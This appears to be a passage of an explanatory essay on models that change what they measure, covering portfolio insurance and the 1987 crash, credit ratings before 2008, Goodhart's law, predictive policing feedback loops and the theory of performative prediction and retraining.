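Kyle and Obizhaeva think the sceptics misjudged how prices respond in a very large market. They start from more than 400,000 orders in individual American shares between 2001 and 2005, placed when institutions moved portfolios from one manager to another. For a benchmark share with 40 million dollars of daily trading and a daily volatility of 2 percent, an order for 1 percent of a day's volume moves the price by about 0.05 percent. They then scale this up to other markets:

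$$\Delta \ln P = 0.0005 \times \left(\frac{\text{daily dollar volume}}{40\text{ million}}\right)^{1/3} \times \left(\frac{\text{daily volatility}}{0.02}\right)^{4/3} \times \left(\text{order as \% of daily volume}\right).$$

The formula uses a cube root because separate decisions to buy or sell arrive much faster in a busy market. Selling 5 percent of a day's volume in the whole stock market is therefore like selling 5 percent of a day's volume in one ordinary share every day for months. Over four days insurers sold 13.75 billion dollars of futures and shares, 67 percent of an average day's trading. The formula predicts that these sales would lower prices by 16.8 percent, or by as little as 11.9 percent if volume and volatility come from a longer period before the crash. The conventional assumption that selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by 1 percent predicts a fall of 0.63 percent.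 The Dow fell 32 percent from Wednesday to its low on Tuesday.

This is the best quantitative case against portfolio insurance, but it depends on a disputed step. Kyle and Obizhaeva assume that an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. They acknowledge in an earlier draft (Kyle and Obizhaeva 2016) that a square-root rule, under which large orders have proportionally less effect, fits their data on ordinary orders better. The straight-line rule does slightly better only for the very largest orders in the most active shares. A square-root rule predicts far smaller crashes. The straight-line formula also has a mixed record for other crashes: it predicts a fall of 46 percent for October 1929, when prices fell 25 percent, and 0.6 percent for the "flash crash" of May 2010, when they fell 5 percent.

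People on both sides had some stake in the answer. Leland and Rubinstein had been in the portfolio insurance business, Miller had led an inquiry for the Mercantile Exchange, and Kyle had worked on the staff of the Task Force. The evidence from the trading days makes it hard to believe that the insurers' effect was under 1 percent. But they clearly did not start the fall, and even by the highest of these estimates, about half of it had other causes.

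### The skew that followed

Since the crash, implied volatility in S&P 500 options has been higher at low strike prices instead of flat across strikes. This makes low-strike options much more expensive. In the running example, a one-year put with a strike price of 80, which pays only if the share loses more than a fifth of its value, costs 0.69 at an implied volatility of 20 percent and 2.56 at 30 percent.

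Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated the probabilities implied by option prices after the crash. A fall of about 36 percent over a year had become about 10 times as likely as under the lognormal assumption, and a fall of about 46 percent about 100 times as likely. These "risk-neutral" probabilities combine how likely investors think a fall is with how much they will pay to be protected from it, so they are not simply forecasts. *Implied Probability Distributions* adds that the implied distribution's lopsidedness and tail thickness changed abruptly at the crash but were remarkably stable before and after it.

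MacKenzie reads this as a self-undermining effect. Funds used the model to hedge, their hedging deepened a fall that was practically impossible under the model, and option prices have departed from the model ever since. The rival reading is that the model had always been wrong about crashes and traders finally noticed. In support of this reading, the Dow had fallen 12.8 percent on 28 October 1929 and 11.7 percent the next day, long before the formula existed. Constantinides and colleagues also found that index options were already mispriced before the 1987 crash.

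Both readings predict a sudden break in October 1987, so the date does not help us choose between them. The skew's persistence fits the second reading somewhat better. If traders had feared only portfolio insurance, the skew would probably have faded as that strategy lost favour. But both readings could be true, because traders could have learned about a risk that was there all along from a crash that the model's use made worse. How far the skew counts as a self-undermining effect then depends on how much smaller the crash would have been without portfolio insurance, which is unsettled, and on whether traders would have learned the same thing from a smaller crash.

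### Circuit breakers

The Task Force recommended circuit breakers, meaning price limits and trading halts coordinated across the markets for shares, futures and options. In 1988 the New York Stock Exchange adopted a rule that stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400, and the futures exchanges introduced matching halts. The halts are meant to give buyers time, because an insurer following a formula can sell at once, while an investor looking for bargains needs to gather information and decide what shares are worth.

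The rebound during Tuesday's futures halt is some evidence that halting trading can work, but the renewed fall afterwards suggests that a halt may only postpone the selling. The prospect of a halt can also make things worse. On the Monday, the last 100 points of the early-afternoon fall came after reports began to circulate that the New York exchange might close. Circuit breakers are also a problem for anyone copying an option, because the formula assumes continuous trading and the exchanges now had a rule for stopping it just when a hedger most needs to trade. In *The Big Bad Wolf and the Rational Market*, MacKenzie (2004) argues that market design is always a political question, though people seldom recognise it as one.

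### What a test in early 1987 would have missed

Suppose a pension fund had asked for a careful test of portfolio insurance in early 1987. Index option prices matched the formula closely. Share prices had not been unusually volatile, so the strategy would have done well on recent data, and a trial with one fund's money would probably have gone smoothly too. A cautious tester might have run the strategy on prices from the 1929 crash and found that the hedge fell behind when prices dropped too fast. But that test could not have shown how the fund's sales would affect prices, because historical prices are fixed.

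The danger came from the number of funds using the strategy, and no test of the formula on past prices measured that. In the rough calculation above, with m at 10, a 10 percent fall becomes 25 percent when insurers cover 3 percent of the market. With a quarter of that coverage, about the level at the start of the year, the same fall becomes less than 12 percent. The formula and each fund's instructions are the same in both cases. The Task Force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity". Each insurer could see that futures were easy to sell on an ordinary day, and planned as if they would be just as easy to sell when all the others were selling too.

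Some people saw the problem coming. Kyle and Obizhaeva report that accurate estimates of the potential selling were published months before the crash, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission had published a study describing a cascade of sales by portfolio insurers. On the day of the crash, academics were holding a conference about a possible "market meltdown" caused by portfolio insurance. Kyle told the Smith School of Business (2014) that "useful early warning systems are feasible", and by October 1987 part of the calculation was simple. A 10 percent fall would oblige insurers to sell at least 12 billion dollars of shares, more than half of an average day's trading. The calculation still lacked a figure for how far prices would have to drop to attract that many buyers. Economists' later estimates of the drop needed to absorb the insurers' actual sales range from under 1 percent to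 17 percent.

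## Which other models changed what they measured?

Models in banking, economic policy and perhaps policing have also changed what they measured, though some widely used models seem to have changed very little. Before the banking crisis of 2007–08, bankers studied the models that credit-rating agencies used and built securities to exploit them. This is the closest precedent for a developer who optimises an AI system against a published safety test, because the bankers acted deliberately, whereas portfolio insurers did not set out to defeat the formula they relied on.

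### Credit ratings before 2008

A rating agency such as Standard & Poor's grades debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. The grades run from AAA for the safest debts, through BBB, to BB and below for "junk". Before 2008, many institutional investors could buy only or mainly debts rated BBB or better, and regulators relied on ratings to help decide how much shareholders' capital a bank had to hold against losses. Bank managers wanted to hold as little capital as they could, because investors judge a bank partly by its profits divided by its capital.

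For much of the twentieth century, experienced analysts at rating agencies rated fairly simple corporate bonds. From the 1980s, banks increasingly sold packages of debts instead. A mortgage-backed security might contain several thousand home loans, and a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) might contain pieces of many such securities. The agencies turned to mathematical models to rate these packages. MacKenzie and Bamford recount in New Left Review that the agencies published the details of these models and let banks download them as software. A bank could propose a pool of loans, run the software, swap some of the loans and run it again until the pool earned the rating it wanted. Two people told MacKenzie they had helped build programs that automated this search.

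Suppose a rating model treats two loans as equally risky because the borrowers have similar credit scores and deposits. One loan pays 6 percent interest and the other pays 9, probably because the second carries some risk that the model leaves out. A bank that wants the highest income at a given rating will choose the 9 percent loan every time. After thousands of such choices, its pool will consist largely of loans whose risk the model underestimates, even if nobody lied about any of them.

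The securities' ratings stayed broadly the same over the years while the loans inside them got worse. Demand for high-interest loans also encouraged reckless lending. Securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) eventually defaulted at around a hundred times the rates Standard & Poor's had assumed in its 2006 model for CDOs.

MacKenzie and Bamford argue that the model's 2006 assumptions were defensible given experience up to then, and that bankers could exploit the model to build securities that violated those assumptions. A simpler explanation is that the model was wrong about house prices. The hundredfold gap does not show which explanation is right, because a collapse in house prices would have caused heavy losses even on carefully chosen loans. The better evidence is that the loans got worse while their ratings did not, which falling house prices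 cannot explain.

### Risk limits and forced selling

Banks can also undermine a risk model without trying to exploit it, if enough of them follow it at once. Long-Term Capital Management was an investment fund set up in 1993, with Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes among its partners. When the prices of two closely related assets drifted apart, it bought the cheaper one and sold the other short. If the prices came back together, the fund made a small profit whatever the rest of the market did, and it borrowed heavily to make that profit worthwhile. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, the fund was very careful, and tested its positions against extreme events, including a fall of a third in stock markets in one day.

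Many of the world's leading banks held broadly similar positions, whether they had copied the fund or found the same trades themselves. They also used a measure called value-at-risk, the loss that a position should exceed on, say, only one day in a hundred. If daily price changes follow a bell curve with typical size σ, a position worth P has a value-at-risk of about

$$\text{VaR} = 2.33\,\sigma P.$$

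Suppose a trader holds a $100 million position with a σ of 1 percent and has a value-at-risk limit of $2.5 million. The position's value-at-risk is $2.33 million, which is within the limit. If σ doubles, the value-at-risk rises to $4.66 million, and the trader has to sell about $46 million of the position to get back under the limit.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its rouble debt. Frightened investors moved into the safest and most easily traded assets, which were generally the ones the fund had sold short. Losses pushed bank traders to their limits, and many tried to get out of similar positions at once. Their trades moved prices further and caused loosely related markets to move together, so spreading money across those markets no longer gave much protection. Arbitrageurs normally narrow the gaps between related prices, but the limits were now forcing them out. According to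 one account, the fund's risk model implied that its August losses were unlikely to occur even once in the lifetime of the universe.

The fund's collapse in September was more like Robert K. Merton's story of the sound bank. News of its difficulties spread, the firms it traded with took as much of its collateral as they could, and a group of banks had to rescue it with $3.6 billion. The essay describes the evidence on forced selling as still largely anecdotal, and also cites the holiday season, when there are fewer buyers, as a cause.

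People who foresee such a loop can choose a model that prevents it. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyer and the seller of every exchange-traded option in the United States. In 1987, the Federal Reserve had to step in to save the corporation's leading member firm. The corporation protects itself by collecting deposits, called margin, and uses a mathematical model to set the amount.

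A model based on the bell curve can make a crisis worse. Suppose prices move by 1 percent a day for a hundred days and then by 20 percent in a single day. The usual estimate of volatility jumps from 1 percent to 2.2 percent, so the required margin more than doubles overnight. Firms that have just lost money then have to post more margin, and may have to sell assets to raise it.

In Chicago in 1999–2000, MacKenzie was surprised to find the corporation using Lévy distributions, which the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had championed in the 1960s and most financial economists had since abandoned. A number called α, between 0 and 2, sets how common extreme movements are. At 2 the distribution is the bell curve, and below 2 its tails are so fat that its variance is infinite. The corporation settled on about 1.65. Because this model already allows for occasional extreme movements, a single one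 hardly changes its estimates, so margin requirements do not suddenly rise. The staff assumed that extreme losses were likely in order to make them less likely, a strategy MacKenzie and Bamford call "deliberate counterperformativity".

This is good evidence of what the staff intended, but we don't know how many crises the choice prevented. If the choice did make extreme movements rarer, the model would look too pessimistic, and a tester might recommend going back to the bell curve.

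### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Economists had been worrying about this kind of problem for decades. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that it need not. Suppose that publishing a forecast ŷ between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome R(ŷ), also between 0 and 1. If R has no sudden jumps, there is at least one forecast for which

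$$\hat{y} = R(\hat{y}),$$

so it comes true even though people react to it. For example, if a forecast that a share ŷ of drivers will take a certain road scares some of them away, the actual share might be 0.8 − 0.6ŷ. A forecast of 50 percent is then correct. The difficulty is that the forecaster has to know how people will react, and data from before the first forecast may give no clue.

Robert Lucas made a related objection to the models that governments used to choose economic policies. Economists estimated these models from past data and used them to predict the effects of a new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that people's decisions depend on the policies they expect, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

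A standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment u falls below 5 percent only when inflation π is higher than people expected:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^{e}).$$

While the government keeps average inflation at 2 percent, people expect 2 percent, and the data on unemployment (u) and inflation (π) fit the line u = 6 − 0.5π. An economist who trusts that line will predict that 6 percent inflation would cut unemployment from 5 percent to 3 percent. But if the government adopts 6 percent as its policy, people come to expect it and unemployment goes back to 5 percent, because the line held only while people expected 2 percent.

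Lucas's argument allows for good forecasts as long as policy stays the same. He proposed building models from things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. His critique also covers policy changes unrelated to any model, so it describes a model changing what it measured only when the government chose the new policy because of the model.

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The amount of money people held had followed incomes and interest rates fairly closely, and officials hoped to use that relation to control the money supply. After 1971 the money supply grew much faster than the relation predicted. Officials had also removed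 limits on bank lending that year, so the attempt at control was not the only change.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is broader than Goodhart's. Goodhart was talking about a relation between two quantities. The Bank could still count money accurately, but the count was no longer related to the rest of the economy in the same way. Credit ratings failed in the same way, because a borrower's credit score could be correct and still predict default less well than before.

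### Predictive policing

Police records cover only the crimes that police know about, and those depend partly on where officers go and what they look for. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) gives an example from New York, where police changed their enforcement strategy in the early 1990s. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, but marijuana use is unlikely to have risen twentyfold. Predictive policing software uses past records to suggest where to send patrols. If those patrols then record more crime, the new records could confirm the software's predictions and lead it to send more patrols to the same places.

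In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated predictive policing in Oakland, California. They applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, to the city's records of drug crimes. The algorithm adapts a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks. They also estimated actual drug use from a national health survey. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Following the algorithm would have exposed Black residents to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents.

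Lum and Isaac then simulated the loop by adding 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and feeding the result back in. The algorithm predicted more and more crime in the targeted places compared with the rest of the city. Both researchers had worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, whose *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* point out that this result does not depend on the estimates of drug use, so even records that were representative at the start would become unrepresentative. The result still depends on the extra 20 percent, which Lum and Isaac assumed, as no police officer followed the algorithm's advice in their study.

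Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved mathematically how such a loop can arise. They imagine one officer, two areas A and B, and an urn with a coloured ball for each crime recorded in each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. With n for the number of balls and λ for the chance that a visit finds a crime, the probability that the next new record comes from area A is

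$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}.$$

An unbiased sample would give λ<sub>A</sub>/(λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>). The extra factors n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> appear because past records determine where the officer patrols. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the final division of patrols depends on the initial records and on luck, so the system never detects that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, all patrols eventually go to the second area.

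This can take a very long time. By a rough calculation from the same formula, if the two areas start with equal records, the total number of records has to grow about tenfold before the second area's share rises from 50 to 56 percent. The loop runs faster if the rates are further apart or if the software discards old records, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas, giving each record a 1 percent chance of being deleted each day. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100 percent. When they gave equal weight to crimes that residents reported, the error shrank but did not vanish.

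One correction for uneven patrols is to discard a share of the crimes officers discover in each area equal to the share of time they spend there. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in area A and 10 percent in area B, the software should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, both areas then contribute equally to the data. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to about the right proportions. But the model assumes that officers discover crimes at the true rate and that their presence does not deter any.

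The direction of any bias may depend on the city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that simulated patrols became concentrated in Baltimore too, but without the bias against Black neighbourhoods that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

There is less field evidence. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013, researchers decided at random each day whether officers received a patrol map made by PredPol's algorithm or one made by a human analyst. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between the two. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the places the algorithm picked as in those the analysts picked, but the algorithm's places also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was similar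 in two divisions and lower in the third.

The trial does not refute the simulations, because the software in Los Angeles learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Victims usually report these crimes, so the extra arrests did not feed back into its predictions. Isaac adds that the analysis counted arrests of every kind, although property crimes made up only about 11 percent of arrests in one of the divisions. Both sides had something at stake, since Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol and Isaac had co-written the Oakland study.

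Patrols can also reduce recorded crime by deterring it. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) used data from a large American jurisdiction where police follow such software, and found that the patrols the software prompted reduced serious property crime. A successful prediction of burglary could therefore reduce recorded burglaries, while a prediction of drug possession could increase recorded drug offences. There is good evidence that patrols change crime and arrest records, but the runaway loop, in which software retrained on those records sends ever more patrols to the same places, has so far appeared only in simulations and proofs.

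### Models that changed little

By 2015 more than half of American public schools had a system to identify students who might drop out. Wisconsin's education department ran one from 2012 to 2023. Each year the system scored every public middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test results and family income.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined almost a decade of data on more than 200,000 students. The scores were accurate. Nearly 97 percent of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 70 percent of those labelled high-risk. To test whether the high-risk label itself made a difference, they compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. These students are otherwise much alike, so the label is the most likely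 reason for any gap in graduation. The label appeared to raise graduation by 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 percent, so the system may have had no effect or may have helped a useful number of students.

About two-thirds of districts logged in regularly to look at the scores. But the department only recommended that schools prioritize high-risk students, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it gave them no set instructions for acting on a score and did not systematically record what help students received. Schools may also have learned little from the scores that they could use. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that choosing students by the characteristics of their school and district would have worked just as well. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts, and more accurate scores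 would not have given those schools more teachers.

Results elsewhere are similar. In a federal trial with 73 schools, a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. Isaac reports two similar findings in policing. A randomised trial of predictive software in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant change in property crime, and a study of Chicago's list of people at risk of violence found no measurable effect on homicides.

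The effect of game theory on American radio-spectrum auctions is less certain. MacKenzie gives it as an example of a theory that may have made little difference. In Wisconsin, researchers could compare similar groups of students on either side of a cut-off. Without a similar comparison for the auctions, it is hard to tell whether the effect was small or large.

### When to expect an effect

Historians and sociologists tend to write about models that caused trouble, so these cases probably make large effects look more common than they are. Still, the differences between them suggest what to look for.

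Wide adoption matters because one user is usually too small to change anything. A single bank obeying its risk limits in August 1998 would have done little harm. How much adoption it takes depends on the environment. Portfolio insurance covered only about 3 percent of the stock market before the 1987 crash.

Adopting a model has little effect unless people act on its output. Wisconsin's schools had accurate scores and looked at them often, but nobody required them to respond in any particular way. A bank's traders, by contrast, had to stay within its risk limit.

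The action also has to affect the quantity that the model measures. Whether it does can depend on a seemingly minor choice of data. The same policing algorithm is much more prone to a runaway feedback loop when it learns from drug arrests than from burglaries reported by victims. In clinical risk models, the feedback is direct because treatment changes the outcome that the model predicts.

A model can change what it measures even when nobody is trying to exploit it, as happened with the traders of 1998 and in the simulation of Oakland's patrols. But when people can profit from a model's errors, that changes which errors matter. A rating model that misjudges one kind of borrower in a thousand is nearly harmless on ordinary loans. Once banks can profit from finding those borrowers, they may fill whole securities with them.

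## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has changed?

When a model's accuracy falls, developers usually retrain it on recent data. If the model's own use has changed those data, the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one, and its use then changes the data again. Since 2020, computer scientists have worked out when this cycle settles on a stable model and which model that is. The resulting model can pass every accuracy test and still leave people worse off than they were before anyone used it.

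### A lender's forecasts

Suppose a lender's records show that 10 percent of its borrowers default. The lender begins to set interest rates according to predicted default. Each percentage point of predicted default raises interest enough to add half a point of actual default. With p for the predicted rate and d for the actual rate, both in percent,

$$d = 10 + 0.5\,p.$$

The first model predicts that 10 percent of borrowers will default, but 15 percent do. The lender retrains on the new records and the model predicts 15 percent, but 17.5 percent default. The next predictions are 17.5 and 18.75, and with further retraining they approach 20. At 20 the prediction is right again, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. An analyst who tests the model's accuracy then will find nothing wrong, although defaults have doubled. Because the errors shrank from 5 points to 2.5 and then 1.25, the analyst might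 think the model was improving.

If each predicted point adds b points of actual default instead of half a point, the prediction that comes true is

$$p^{*} = \frac{10}{1-b}.$$

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from p* by b, so the predictions settle only if b lies between −1 and 1. A negative b means predictions prevent defaults, for example because the lender offers payment holidays when it expects borrowers to default.

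| Effect of one predicted point (b) | Successive predictions, in percent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 … | settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 … | settles near 6.7 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 … | never settles |

With b at −0.5, the first model's warnings cut defaults to 5 percent. The retrained model then predicts 5 percent, so the lender offers less help and defaults rise to 7.5 percent. With further retraining, the default rate settles near 6.7 percent, which is better than the original 10 but worse than after the first model. With b at −1, the help prevents every default, so the next model predicts none, the lender stops helping, and 10 percent default again. A prediction of 5 percent would have come true, but the retrained models keep alternating between 0 and 10.

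### The general theory

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this kind of loop into the language of machine learning. A model has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The "distribution map" D takes a model to the data that appear when people use it, so D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes under model θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a single case z. The "performative risk" is the average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

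$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. Retraining makes a similar assumption one round at a time, by choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable point, θ<sub>PS</sub>, is a model that this step leaves unchanged, such as the prediction of 20 percent. The best achievable model, θ<sub>PO</sub>, has the lowest performative risk.

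Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point, wherever it starts, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The three constants are:

- **ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model.** If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far.
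- **γ, the strong convexity of the loss.** It sets how sharply the loss must curve upwards around its lowest point. A high γ means that a modest change in the data cannot move the best-fitting model far.
- **β, the smoothness of the loss.** It limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the lender's case, with squared error as the loss and rates written as fractions, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round, as it did above. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining never converges in some cases.

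### Stable and best are different

A second theorem limits how far a stable point can be from the best achievable model:

$$\lVert \theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\rVert \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

L<sub>z</sub> is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, but it applies to every stable point, whether or not retraining would reach it.

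For the lender the two models are a long way apart. At the stable prediction of 20 percent, the average squared error per borrower is

$$0.2\times(1-0.2)^2 + 0.8\times(0-0.2)^2 = 0.16.$$

If the lender predicted that nobody would default, and so charged no extra interest, 10 percent would default and the average error would be only 0.10. For predictions in between, the performative risk is 0.1 + 0.3p, where p is the predicted default rate as a fraction, so predicting zero gives the lowest risk. That prediction understates the default rate, but its average error is lower because it causes fewer defaults.

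These models are 20 percentage points apart, and the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most 50 points. The guarantee is more useful when the model's influence is weak. If each percentage point of predicted default raised the actual default rate by a twentieth of a point, the stable prediction would be 10.5 percent, the best prediction would be 8.3 percent, and the theorem would limit the gap to 5 points.

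Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. Developers can check for stability by collecting current data, fitting a new model and seeing whether it does any better. They can't check this way whether a model is the best achievable, because they would need the data that other models would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish two ways to lower the performative risk, which they call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the present data better, and steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier, as the lender who predicts zero does.

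### When the model's influence is strong

The convergence theorem requires the data to respond weakly and smoothly to the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call these restrictions "patently false in practice", because people often act on predictions by applying a cut-off.

Suppose the lender gives borrowers free debt advice whenever the model predicts a default rate of 8 percent or more, and the advice cuts defaults from 10 percent to 4 percent. If the model predicts 10 percent, the lender gives the advice and 4 percent of borrowers default. The retrained model then predicts 4 percent, so the lender gives no advice and 10 percent default. No stable point exists, because every prediction of 8 percent or more leads to a default rate of 4 percent and every lower prediction leads to 10 percent.

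The objection is more about how smoothly the data changes when the model changes than about how much it changes. Wisconsin's dropout system also had a cut-off, yet crossing it had no clearly detectable effect on graduation. When people's scores are well spread out, a small change to the model moves only a few people across the cut-off, so the data as a whole may still change fairly smoothly. Cut-offs cause the most trouble when many people have almost the same score.

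Even without cut-offs, strong influence can make a stable point hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides et al., 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding one can be at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting an institution choose at random among several models. The lender could predict 8 percent on a third of days and slightly under 8 percent on the others. Then 4 percent of borrowers default on the first kind of day and 10 percent on the second. The default rate averages 8 percent over all days, so no single prediction would fit the combined records noticeably better. Such a mixture always exists when the loss is convex, however the data respond. But this lender's prediction isn't close to the truth on any day, so the mixture stops the endless retraining without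 making the forecasts accurate.

An institution also has to find the mixture, and each attempt requires deploying another model. The method in Farina and Perdomo's paper needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A large platform that can release a few dozen models a year might manage that for a scorecard with ten parameters, but not for a neural network with billions, whose loss is not convex anyway.

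Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong influence. He assumes that part of every outcome does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video on a platform that decides which videos to promote. In the lender's case this "stable signal" is the original 10 percent. If b is 1.2, plain retraining gives 10, 22, 36.4 and so on upwards. Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation, which changes the update to

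$$p_{t+1} = \frac{10 + b\,p_t}{1+\delta}.$$

The predictions now settle whenever b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ at 1, they settle at 12.5 percent, but at that prediction 25 percent of borrowers default.

Hardt accepts this limit and writes that the ranking of the alternatives is still valid, but the absolute numbers are not. If the response stays constant, two rounds of retraining are enough to work out b and correct the numbers. A ranking may be enough for a video platform, but a lender has to know how many people will default. Even the ranking is reliable only if everyone responds to the model in the same way. Suppose one group of borrowers has an underlying default rate of 10 percent and a b of 0.5, and another has an underlying rate of 12 percent and a b of 0.2. Retraining settles at 20 percent for the first group and 15 percent for the second, so the group that was safer to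 begin with now looks riskier.

### Retraining in hospitals

Measuring a distribution map directly would require deploying many different models and recording the data that followed each one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that this could be very expensive or even unethical, and know of nobody who has done it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations.

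The best-known clinical simulation is by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, summarised in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023). It used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions to simulate the use of models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. When a hospital used a mortality model and retrained it once, the model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of surviving patients whom it correctly leaves unflagged. When the hospital used a kidney model first and then built a mortality model from the resulting records, the mortality model lost 8 to 15 percent. When it used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

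As with readmission models, the likely mechanism is that doctors save some of the patients the model flags, so the next model learns from the records that those warning signs matter less than they do. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes such models as potential "victims of their own success". The ranges are wide, and any simulation of this kind has to assume how often doctors act on a warning and how much that helps the patient.

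Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily harm patients, but retraining a model on data it has changed can. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives an invented example in which about half of all cases end badly without an alarm, compared with about one in 33 with an alarm that prompts effective action. Retraining the alarm on these results produces a model that stops warning about people with high-risk features, because they hardly ever come to harm in the new data. Outcomes then get worse again. Boeken and colleagues would instead train the model to predict what would happen without the alarm, though records made while the alarm is running are generally not enough to estimate that.

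Self-confirming models pose a different problem, because retraining can remove the sign that something is wrong. The radiotherapy case from van Amsterdam and colleagues is hypothetical and gives no survival figures, but suppose, as before, that withholding treatment cuts six-month survival among patients with fast-growing tumours from 40 percent to 20 percent. The original model still predicts 40 percent for this group, so anyone comparing predictions with results can see a discrepancy. If the hospital retrains, the new model correctly predicts 20 percent and the discrepancy disappears. Fast-growing tumours still have the worse outlook, so the hospital keeps withholding treatment. The retrained model is a stable point, and the 20 extra deaths per 100 patients continue.

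Van Amsterdam and colleagues also work out when a change in accuracy does reveal harm. They consider a simple setting in which a hospital used to treat either everyone or nobody, and now decides whom to treat using a model with one yes-or-no characteristic. Suppose the model predicts survival and the hospital treats the patients with the better outlook. If the model becomes better at telling survivors from non-survivors, its use has harmed patients if the hospital used to treat everyone, and helped them if it used to treat nobody. This holds however accurate the model was on the old records.

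Regular retraining is still good advice when something other than the model changes the data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model built on data from 2016 and 2017 to emergency-department records from 2018 to 2023. The records already existed, so the predictions could not affect anyone's care. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. If a model's accuracy falls, a hospital therefore needs to know why before it retrains the model.

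### Language models trained on their own text

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. As people publish more model-written text, later models learn from it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on text from its own earlier generations. According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), the text became much less varied and eventually stopped resembling the original training data, an outcome known as model collapse.

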